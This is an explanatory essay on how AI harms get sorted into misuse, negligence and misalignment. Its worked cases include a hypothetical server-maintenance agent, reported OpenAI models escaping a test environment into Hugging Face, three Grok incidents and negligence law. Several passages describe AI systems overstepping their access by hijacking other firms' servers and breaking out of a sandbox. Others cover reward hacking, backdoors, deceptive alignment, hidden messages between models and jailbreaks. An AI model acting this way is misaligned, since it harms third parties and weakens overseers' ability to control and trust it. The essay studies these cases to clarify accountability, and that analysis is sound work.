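# Misuse, negligence and misalignment as competing priorities for AI safety

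## Three ways AI can cause harm, and the dispute over which comes first

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by cause. A person may use an AI system to do harm, which is misuse. The company that builds or offers the system may be careless, which is negligence. Or the system may act on aims or dispositions that its developers and users did not intend, which is misalignment. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how to divide their effort among these causes, and about whether stressing one cause lets companies escape blame for another.

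To distinguish the causes, suppose a web-hosting company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent logs in to another firm's servers, deletes files and takes down that firm's website.

The agent is built around a model, the program that learned from large amounts of data how to write text, code and commands. Customers usually use a product, which combines the model with whatever a company puts around it, such as the screen where users type their orders, the passwords the agent holds, the filters that block some requests and the staff who watch what it does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between a model and the larger "system" that contains it. The developer is the organisation that builds or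 adapts the model or product, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to work, here the hosting company. One company can be both.

In one version of the story, an employee of the hosting company has a grudge against the other firm and orders the attack, and the agent obeys. This is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

Perhaps the employee asked only for a clear-out of old files. The developer never tested whether the agent could tell its owner's servers from anyone else's, although a trial customer had reported exactly this mix-up a month earlier. This is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable developer or deployer would have taken against a foreseeable harm. (A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in that position would have expected harm of that kind. Courts add further conditions.)

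The employee might instead have asked for a faster website, and the developer might have done all the usual tests. The agent still takes over the other firm's servers for their computing power, despite an instruction to stay off other people's machines. This is misalignment, because the agent does something nobody ordered or wanted.

The other firm loses the same files in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The developer can stop the employee with a grudge by training the model to refuse such orders and by closing the account. A careless developer needs a reason to test, such as a rule or the threat of a lawsuit. A misaligned agent needs different training, or controls that work even when training has failed. More than one label can apply to the same case, such as when a developer negligently releases a misaligned agent, because misuse concerns a person's intention, negligence concerns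 a standard of care, and misalignment concerns the system.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote in its summary that the models, "operating under reduced safeguards, took actions that were misaligned" with their assigned tasks. This describes both the company's decision to reduce safeguards and the models' disposition to act in misaligned ways, and much of the present dispute is about which of them to treat as the cause.

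### Where the division came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of real AI systems. It describes five problems, chosen so that researchers could run experiments on them straight away, and sorts them by where the design process goes wrong. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

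Sometimes the designers give the robot the wrong objective. It knocks over a vase because it can work faster that way (a side effect), or, if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it disables its own vision (reward hacking). Sometimes the designers know what they want but cannot check often enough whether the robot is doing it, so the robot may throw away a lost phone as if it were a sweet wrapper. Sometimes the objective is fine but the robot learns badly. It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carries habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

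The 2016 definition of accidents covers much of what researchers now call misalignment, but it is wider. It also includes cases where developers "are not careful about the learning process" or make simple implementation errors, without assigning blame for either. People still disagree about whether the word "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. Amodei and colleagues mention in passing that public discussions often called accident risk "AI safety", which gave one group of causes the name of the whole field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five original problems with real deployments to look for difficulties the framework had missed.

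*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) dealt specifically with deliberate harm. It defined malicious use loosely, as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Two of its 26 authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper, so the two papers reflect a division of labour more than a split between rival schools.

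One of the 2018 scenarios also involves a cleaning robot. An attacker pays cash for a robot of the brand a ministry uses and hides a bomb inside it. The robot enters the ministry's car park at night, follows the ministry's own robots into the lift, and sweeps floors with them until it recognises the finance minister. Then it drives up to her and explodes. The robot has not malfunctioned at any point. In another scenario, criminals use machine learning to find software flaws and demand 300 euros each from tens of millions of people for access to their phones and laptops.

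Brundage and colleagues did not cover competitors who mean no harm but cut corners on safety to get ahead of each other, though they called this kind of threat "real, important, and urgent." Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) took it up in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They wrote that analysts by then commonly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and that both categories drew attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers risks that arise from incentives and competition among many actors rather than from one actor's malice or error. As a rough test, a risk is structural if the danger would have stayed about the same even if one person had behaved better.

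Nuclear deterrence is their clearest example. A country feels safe from surprise attack as long as enough of its missiles would survive for it to strike back. AI that sifts large amounts of sensor data might help a rival find its submarines and missiles. A government that fears this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely even though nobody misused it and no system failed, and the fighting might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added that it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

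Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a real crash that fits their scheme less neatly. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe rightly present this as an example of how incentives can cause harm. Many people would also call it negligence, which has no separate category in their scheme. How careful engineers are falls under accidents, and the pressure on them falls under structure.

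Later classifications mostly keep this gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, names misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as the causes, and treats corporate indifference as an "amplifier" that makes all of them worse. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (the effects of widespread use on society, such as lost jobs).

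*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. It lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, where a "mistake" is a harm that the AI system did not know it would cause. None of these lists includes a company's failure to take an obvious precaution as a separate cause. Shah and colleagues group harms by the kind of remedy that would help, and they mostly consider technical remedies. The concept of negligence entered the discussion from law.

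### What people disagree about

There are really three disputes here, and it is easy to slide from one into another.

The most familiar dispute is about how much attention each cause of harm deserves. Attention here is partly a matter of money and staff, since a researcher who builds filters against requests for weapons advice has less time to study whether a model conceals what it is doing. It is also partly a matter of computing power, because chips that run a monitoring system are not available for training the next model.

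Legal duties also set priorities. A rule that makes companies vet their customers mainly addresses misuse, while a rule that makes them pay for damage after skipping a test addresses negligence. A company gives up income when it holds back a finished model to fix a fault, so outsiders can probably learn more about its priorities from which faults it delays a release to fix than from its statements of principle.

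Companies set out some of these choices in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards each one triggers. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They add that most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to make some of them legal requirements.

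The Google DeepMind plan names four areas of risk but addresses only two, misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They leave structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer is badly placed to supply. These priorities depend on their focus on harm that would significantly damage humanity. Someone who started from the harms that AI does today could reasonably rank the risks differently.

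They also plan to use monitoring and access controls against both malicious users and a misaligned model, which makes the choice between priorities less stark. The ranking of causes matters most for work that addresses only one of them.

People's priorities depend partly on their background. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed in 2019 that those who worried about misuse looked for lessons in fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can heal or kill, while those who worried about accidents turned to machine learning engineers. Writers close to the AI safety community tend to put misalignment first. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) treats both dangers as potentially catastrophic and describes a tension between preventing one and preventing the other, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible.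 Bengio and colleagues, who write for governments, describe the risks without recommending a particular policy.

A separate dispute, sharpened by the Hugging Face break-in, is about blame. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to both labels. They argue that a model's behaviour results from people's decisions, and that investigators who start with that behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable. The choice of words could matter because, by their account, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

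Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* takes nearly the opposite view. It grants that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, but says that describing the event as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. OpenAI's description has moved in that direction. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue, and later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

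A person's view of which danger should take priority does not determine whom they blame for an incident. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, for example, describes "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the misalignment. Someone can consider misalignment the gravest danger and still want the company held responsible.

The remaining dispute is about whether safety work should aim at the model or the product. Model-level risk comes from what a trained model can do or tends to do wherever people use it, while product-level risk comes from how a company packages, offers, markets and monitors a model for particular users. In the hosting example, a developer could try to produce a model that never accesses a stranger's servers, or the hosting company could withhold the passwords to those servers from the agent.

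Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) are the best-known critics of safety work that focuses only on the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Nguyen and colleagues cite them with approval, so doubts about model-level safety and demands for corporate accountability often appear together.

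A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safeguards belong in the system or its setting, but holds that some belong in the model and rejects blanket statements either way. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, takes a position further from Narayanan and Kapoor's and complains that many proposals for regulation do not address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely.

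## Telling misuse, developer misuse and misalignment apart

Everyone in these disputes assumes that people can tell which cause led to a given harm. That was easy in the hosting example because it included what the employee wanted and what the developer had tested. Investigators of a real event have to find this out, often from a company that expects a lawsuit. Some hypothetical cases are hard to classify even for a reader who knows every fact.

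### Who wanted the outcome?

One way to sort disasters is by who wanted them. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, takes definitions of this kind from common usage in order to criticise them. Under these definitions, a disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it but an error caused it.

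In her counterexample, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans strategy for his business, which will thrive with the system and struggle without it. Many companies already use such systems at a profit. In the long run, though, the systems gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, just as firms keep running petrol vehicles when their leaders sincerely expect climate change to be a catastrophe in a few centuries. Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into a host of thriving twenty-first-century businesses, and nothing else of value is left.

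Grace concludes that this outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and that it makes little sense to trace it to one party's values. It looks like misuse in that it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, but Bob wanted a good income and merely put up with a universe full of nominal businesses. The strange values that won out were the AI's, which looks like misalignment, yet the AI gave Bob what he paid for and he saw the rest coming. Bob made no error, so it was no accident on his part, though it may have been one on the part of the lawmakers or manufacturers who left the decision to him. Grace calls the case "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

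Much of the trouble comes from the word "wanted". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) asked whether people who sort disasters by intention mean that somebody sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what somebody did. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.) Bob sought a thriving business and predicted the rest. If prediction is enough, Bob misused the AI, and by the same reasoning, anyone who drives a car knowing that driving contributes to climate change is misusing the car.

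The narrower sense, in which only someone who seeks the harm is a misuser, is more useful in practice because it separates people who respond to different measures. Someone who seeks the harm will look for another tool when a company blocks the first one. But Bob would happily switch to a harmless system that ran his business equally well, so a better product or a modest tax might be enough to get him to switch.

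The number of buyers also matters, because if Bob had refused, his competitors would still have bought their systems and the universe would have ended up much the same. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rough test, this makes the risk structural. The definitions that Grace criticises don't cover structural risks. More fully described, this is a case in which misaligned systems spread through competition among buyers who foresaw the harm and accepted it. It takes several labels together to cover all of this fairly well.

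### A would-be dictator who loses control

Krueger objects to dividing AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse, partly because the word "accident" seems to him to excuse the people responsible. Rob Bensinger defended the distinction in the comments under the post. He thought the terms might not be ideal but the concepts were very natural, because when an AI does something terrible, its developers either intended it or did not. Krueger then put the question about intention to him.

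Bensinger also proposed a rule for cases that seem to be both misuse and accident. If someone tries to use an AI to become a dictator but fails to align it, he counts the disaster as an accident. He argues that a person's plans for an AI don't matter if the person is "completely unable to achieve that goal", because events would then unfold much as they do in other accidents.

The rule gives a sensible answer when the man loses all control of his AI. Suppose he orders it to take over the government and it kills everyone instead, including him. It might also have killed everyone if he had asked it to cure cancer. The technical problem of making the AI controllable is the same in both cases.

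Partial failures are harder to classify. Suppose the AI arrests the members of parliament and closes the newspapers, as ordered, but stops obeying the dictator six months later. The people who spent those months in prison suffered what he had planned for them. Bensinger applies his rule to anything that belongs to both categories to a significant extent, so he would have to call the whole episode an accident. It seems more accurate to count the intended coup and the unintended loss of control as separate harms.

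Even when the failure is complete, calling the disaster an accident can mislead people about prevention, because it suggests that a better-aligned AI would have averted it. A better-aligned AI would have spared everyone's lives, but it would also have obediently helped the man seize power. Keeping the AI out of his hands would have prevented both outcomes. His intention therefore matters when deciding which precautions to take, even if it didn't change what happened.

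An obedient AI hasn't necessarily been misused, either. Steven Byrnes, another commenter under Krueger's post, imagines a war in which both sides have AGI and humanity dies in the crossfire. Each AGI might have done what its designers intended, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side a bad actor. A single choice between "misuse" and "misalignment" fails to separate what people intended from whether the AI did as they asked.

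### The case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo (2024) went further and proposed dropping the distinction altogether because of the overlap. He did so in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI and offered "in the spirit of a provocation". He argued that people use AI to do harm while it is a tool, but once AI systems are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something by itself. After that, he argued, the process looks much like that of an agent that acted on its own from the start. In the hosting example, the firm whose files disappear would see similar commands on its servers whether a resentful employee or the agent itself had started the attack.

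Ngo adds that engineers who try hard to prevent misuse end up doing much of the work that would prevent misalignment. Companies monitor users for signs of misuse and AI systems for signs of misalignment, using many of the same tools.

He draws a similar parallel between backdoors and deceptive alignment. A backdoor is a hidden trigger someone has planted in a model, such as a phrase that makes it write insecure code. A deceptively aligned model behaves well for now but will pursue different aims when circumstances change. In both cases, certain inputs make the model switch to radically different behaviour, and researchers have to detect the switch before it happens.

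Ngo's remaining technical example pairs jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards, with steganography, in which AI systems hide messages to each other inside innocent-looking text. Both concern whether some input can make a model do something bad. The input usually comes from a human in jailbreaking and from another AI in steganography.

The parallel is closest for monitoring, which Shah and colleagues also plan to use against both dangers. It is weaker for backdoors, because somebody has to plant a backdoor, while deceptive aims might arise in ordinary training without anyone planting them. A developer can guard against backdoors by vetting staff and checking where training data came from, but vetting would not prevent deceptive aims that arise this way. A detector for planted triggers might still help with both, but researchers would have to show that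 it works on behaviour that nobody planted.

Ngo's other argument, about policy, is that "misuse" and "misalignment" each cover threats that differ enormously depending on who is involved. People often worry that terrorists will use openly released models to make biological weapons, which is a reason to restrict such models. But military programmes probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state would have powerful AI whether or not companies released theirs openly. Open models might also help everyone else to defend themselves. Someone who worries mainly about states could therefore want more open release, even though both threats count as misuse. Similarly, a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas poses a different problem from one deployed to a million people or used throughout a major military.

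In place of the two categories, Ngo suggests the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that is trying "to grab power in illegitimate ways". Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are among his examples. The humans might be in charge of the coalition, or the AIs might be, or nobody might know. Ngo thinks that the people trying to stop it can usually do without the answer. ("Misaligned" has a different sense here from the usual one. The coalition is at odds with the rest of society, while the AIs in it may be perfectly faithful to its human members.)

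The size of the coalition matters more to Ngo. People who fear small groups worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about control of it becoming too concentrated. He guesses that US Democrats lean towards the first fear and Republicans towards the second, and he hopes a shared concept would keep AI safety from splitting along the same line.

### What would be lost

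Ngo is persuasive about how to respond while an attack is under way. A security team that sees an agent copying itself to strangers' computers should cut it off before investigating whether anyone ordered the attack. But the answer matters a great deal afterwards, when the company has to choose a remedy. If a customer ordered the attack, other customers' agents are no more dangerous than before. If the agent attacked on its own initiative, closing one account achieves little, because every other customer has an agent built on the same model.

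A company that wrongly blames its model for a customer's misuse might train it to follow orders more faithfully, which would make it a better tool for the next attacker. If the company wrongly blames the customer instead, it leaves the fault in place. Threats of punishment work on people because they usually know about the law and want to stay out of prison, but nobody can count on that with a model. However, a developer can change every copy of a model that it runs by retraining it, and there is no equivalent for criminals.

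Some proposals depend on the difference between misuse and misalignment. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) discusses misuse as the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person an AI system works for. It recommends that governments keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters, limit the open release of the most powerful models so that nobody can strip out their safeguards, and deter misuse through criminal law. The stated aim is to prevent malicious actors from having powerful AI that is aligned to them, whereas for someone working on misalignment, an AI that is aligned to its user is at least part of the goal.

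*Alignment is not all you need* sketches a view on which misuse and misalignment also differ in how many solutions are already available. On this view, society can tackle most misuse with the methods that already stop bioterrorists and with better protection for critical infrastructure, but it has no comparable set of methods for misalignment, despite years of work. If this view is right, merging the two categories could hide the shortage of solutions to misalignment.

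Byrnes argues that having separate words for misuse and misalignment makes it easier to correct a misunderstanding. When he says that AI might kill everyone, he means that it might do so against the wishes of the people who switched it on. Listeners often assume he means that somebody would use AI to do it on purpose, and he reports that some still assume this after he has corrected them many times.

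Ngo's concept is also narrower than the categories it would replace, since it covers only attempts to seize power. A man who uses a chatbot to make a nude picture of a classmate is misusing AI, but he isn't part of any coalition, and a company that lets him do it usually isn't either. For harms like these, we still need to ask what each person intended and what the model did.

### When the developer is the one who misuses the model

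Developer misuse is misuse by the company that makes or builds on the model, or by one of its staff, rather than by a customer. It includes altering the model to do harm. In the hosting example, suppose the resentful employee works for the developer instead, and secretly changes the agent's standing instructions so that it attacks the other firm no matter which customer is using it. The developer can't solve this by banning a user, and retraining the agent wouldn't address the cause, because the agent is following its instructions.

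Three episodes involving Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, come close to this kind of case. Grok answers questions on X, the social network Musk also controls. As with other chatbots, the company writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change what Grok tells millions of people without altering the model itself.

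### The prompt change of May 2025

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a claim about violence against white people in South Africa, when people asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics.

xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which broke the company's policies. xAI also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised new checks on what employees could do to the prompt. It then published Grok's system prompts. This was the second such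 explanation in about three months. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

According to xAI, a person deliberately changed the instructions and the model acted on them. The company's account doesn't establish who did it or why. If an employee wanted to spread a political claim through a supposedly neutral chatbot, this was developer misuse, at least for anyone who counts covert propaganda as a harm. If the employee was trying something out and didn't expect the results, it was closer to carelessness. The word "unauthorized" doesn't settle which it was, because it means only that the employee lacked permission, whatever the intent.

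The episode also shows that the usual definition of misalignment, which refers to aims that "developers and users" did not intend, doesn't cover cases where the developer is divided. One person at xAI presumably intended something like these replies, but the company says that it did not. It seems odd to call the model misaligned for following the only instructions it had. Still, an instruction about a political topic doesn't fully explain a reply to a question about baseball, so the model may also have applied the instruction more widely than its writer meant.

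### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X.

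xAI apologised, removed the old code and again published the system prompt. It also insisted that the fault lay in the prompt and not in the underlying language model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the effect of the old instructions: Grok mirrored the tone and context of posts on X even when these were extremist. Musk gave a slightly different explanation, which was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

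None of this suggests that anyone at xAI wanted the posts, so developer misuse is a poor fit. Some users probably did want them and encouraged the bot. xAI's claim that the model was not at fault is harder to accept, because a human employee told to match the tone of a conversation would have known not to praise Hitler. Being too eager to please is a disposition, and evidently one that xAI didn't intend. Outsiders could learn more by giving Grok's old instructions to other companies' models. If those models didn't go as far in following extremist posts, that would point to Grok's training. If they behaved just as badly, xAI's explanation would be more plausible.

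The harm was also fairly easy to foresee. X carries plenty of extremist posts, so a bot that copies the tone of posts there will eventually copy some of the extremist ones. xAI had seen in May how much damage a few lines of instructions could do. The remedy it promised then targeted employees who edit the prompt without review, and may not have helped against an ordinary update that revived old text.

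### The sexualised images of winter 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users of X. People soon found that they could take a stranger's photograph from a post, ask Grok to undress the person, and share the result on X. The victims were mainly women and girls. The City of Baltimore, which sued in March 2026, alleges that Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, 23,000 of which appeared to depict children (Robert King Law Firm, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the 23,000 as a minimum, but Baltimore's more cautious wording is probably safer.

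The first apparent admission came from the chatbot Grok, which wrote that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was fixing them (Parkin, 2026, *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom*, 5 January). This is weak evidence of what xAI knew or believed, because a chatbot can produce a plausible apology whether or not anyone at the company has found a lapse.

The company's statements put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as for other offences on the site (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). A later statement conceded that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected, and promised to fix any such bug at once (Taylor Wessing, *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes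 and nudification tools increases*, 2026). When Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, again blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026).

This is partly true. Many users clearly meant to humiliate someone, and Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits. But hacking can't account for most of what happened. Vergnolle writes that a picture and a few words were enough, and 3 million images in eleven days is far more than a small group of skilled attackers would probably make.

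The company's early fixes were also partial. It first limited image generation and editing to paying users. In mid-January X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, though only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Taylor Wessing cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make such images the following morning.

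The company's intent is harder to establish. Virginia alleges that the company removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to a lagging product. The state also quotes published prompt materials that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk first laughed at the images and praised X's user growth while they spread. French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle links to.

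If a court found that the company wanted these images because they drew users, that would be developer misuse. If the company only expected the images and accepted them for the sake of growth, it would be in Bob's position, because it did not seek the harm. Virginia's claim that the companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms" with abuse material fits either reading, since a company can release a product intentionally without intending what people do with it. Musk said on 14 January that Grok was supposed to allow partial nudity only of imaginary adults. If he was sincere, his statement is evidence against developer misuse.

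The lawsuits may not settle whether anyone at the company wanted the images to exist. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Oregon adds that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. A judge could accept all of these claims without ruling on intent. The allegations remain unproven, and the European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

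The evidence that the harm was foreseeable is much clearer. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) had complained about the feature when it was still part of a separate app that made it harder to use photographs of real people. In its January letter, it told regulators that the images were not the work of an "AI gone rogue". Vergnolle found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as European law requires, without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Whatever the company expected in December, it knew of the harm by early January, so its responsibility is easier to establish for images from the later weeks than for those from the first few days.

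Misalignment was at most a minor part of this case, because the model seems mostly to have done what people asked. X's terms of service prohibited some of the images, but those terms bind users. They affect a model only if somebody writes them into its instructions or trains it to follow them.

xAI has tried deterrence too. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. The suit may frighten a few others, but no company can sue its way through millions of images, while a change to the editor affects every user at once. Even in a clear case of misuse by customers, the most effective remedy may lie with the developer.

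### Three questions to ask of each case

These cases are easier to describe by asking three separate questions than by choosing one label. Did a person seek to cause the harm? Did the model depart from its instructions? Was the harm foreseeable?

A case is misuse if a person sought the harm, and developer misuse if that person works for the developer. Departing from instructions is an imperfect sign of misalignment, because a model can have a good reason to depart from them, such as refusing to help a murderer, and can also follow them to the letter in a way their writer would hate. Whether a company could have foreseen a harm bears on negligence, but a company that foresaw the harm and took reasonable care to prevent it was not negligent.

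Misuse, negligence and misalignment can occur in any combination. Suppose a saboteur plants a backdoor in a model by slipping poisoned text into training data that the developer never checked. When the trigger appears, the model ignores its user's instructions and deletes the user's files. This is misuse because the saboteur intended the harm, and probably also negligence because the developer could have foreseen the danger. The model also pursued something that neither its developer nor its user intended.

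| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the model depart from its instructions? | Was the harm foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's business-strategy AI | No, but Bob knowingly accepted it | Not in a way that Bob would complain about, though it had aims of its own | Yes, Bob suspected it |
| The would-be dictator who loses control | Yes, but he intended a different harm | Yes | Yes, if he had reason to doubt that he could control the AI |
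| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Someone changed the prompt on purpose, for reasons that are not public | Mostly no, though it may have applied the change too widely | Yes, xAI had reported an unauthorised change in February |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Some users probably did; nothing suggests that xAI did | Partly: matching a post's tone does not require praising Hitler | Yes, since X carries many extremist posts |
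| Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025 to 2026 | Many users did; the company's intention is in dispute | Mostly no | Yes, a consumer group had already complained about the feature |

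## Negligence, and the case of the Hugging Face break-in

Negligence is a judgement about a company's conduct, not about what its model did. In the hosting example, a developer who never tests whether its agent can tell one firm's servers from another's is careless, even if the agent happens never to mix them up. The developer would not be careless if it had run every sensible test and the agent still wiped a stranger's files.

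Carelessness alone does not win a lawsuit. In the US, England and other common-law countries, someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the injured party some care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- Causation: the breach led to the harm.
- Damage: the harm is of a kind that the law compensates, usually an injury to a person or damage to property.

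The firm that lost its files might fail to prove causation if the test the developer skipped would have missed the fault anyway.

### The price of a precaution

The best-known formula for breach of duty comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the care an owner owes depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is careless if B is less than P × L.

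Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the calculation should use the reduction in P. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a check that lowers the chance of a new agent causing a $100 million loss from 6% to 1%. The check prevents 5% of $100 million, or $5 million of expected loss, which is more than it costs, so skipping it is careless. A further $2 million check that removed the last 1% would prevent only $1 million of expected loss. The developer can reasonably skip that one, and the victims get no compensation if the loss then occurs.

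For AI, people rarely know the probabilities. The $2 million check is worth its price if it cuts the chance of the loss by more than 2 percentage points. If one expert expects a cut of half a point and another expects ten, they reach opposite answers with the same formula. With a possible loss of $100 billion, the check would only need to cut the chance by more than 0.002 percentage points, which is far too small a difference to measure. Almost any precaution then passes the formula, and the argument is about whether the disaster could happen at all.

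Some losses are also too large for the developer to pay. If it owns only $30 million, it can't lose more than that, so the check saves it just $1.5 million in expected losses. A purely selfish developer would skip it, even though the formula requires it. Compulsory insurance could help with losses of this size, but probably not with a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurers too.

Courts often skip the calculation and look at what other companies in the industry do. This works badly if the whole industry is lax. Hand dealt with that problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners of these two liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available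 devices".

Strict liability avoids some of these difficulties by making a company pay for a harm whether or not it was careless. US courts apply it to blasting with explosives, keeping wild animals and some defective products. In the example, a 1% chance of a $100 million loss remains after the check. Strict liability shifts that risk to the developer from the victims, who bear it under negligence law. This gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have thought of, and victims don't have to find out what happened inside the company. However, the developer also pays for harms it could not reasonably have prevented, which may discourage useful work. Strict liability doesn't help if the company can't pay, either.

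### Carelessness without a careless person

Hand's formula treats the defendant as a single decision-maker who knows the risks and the costs, but large companies often don't work like that. In 2018, an Uber test car with its emergency braking switched off killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and named this as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company.

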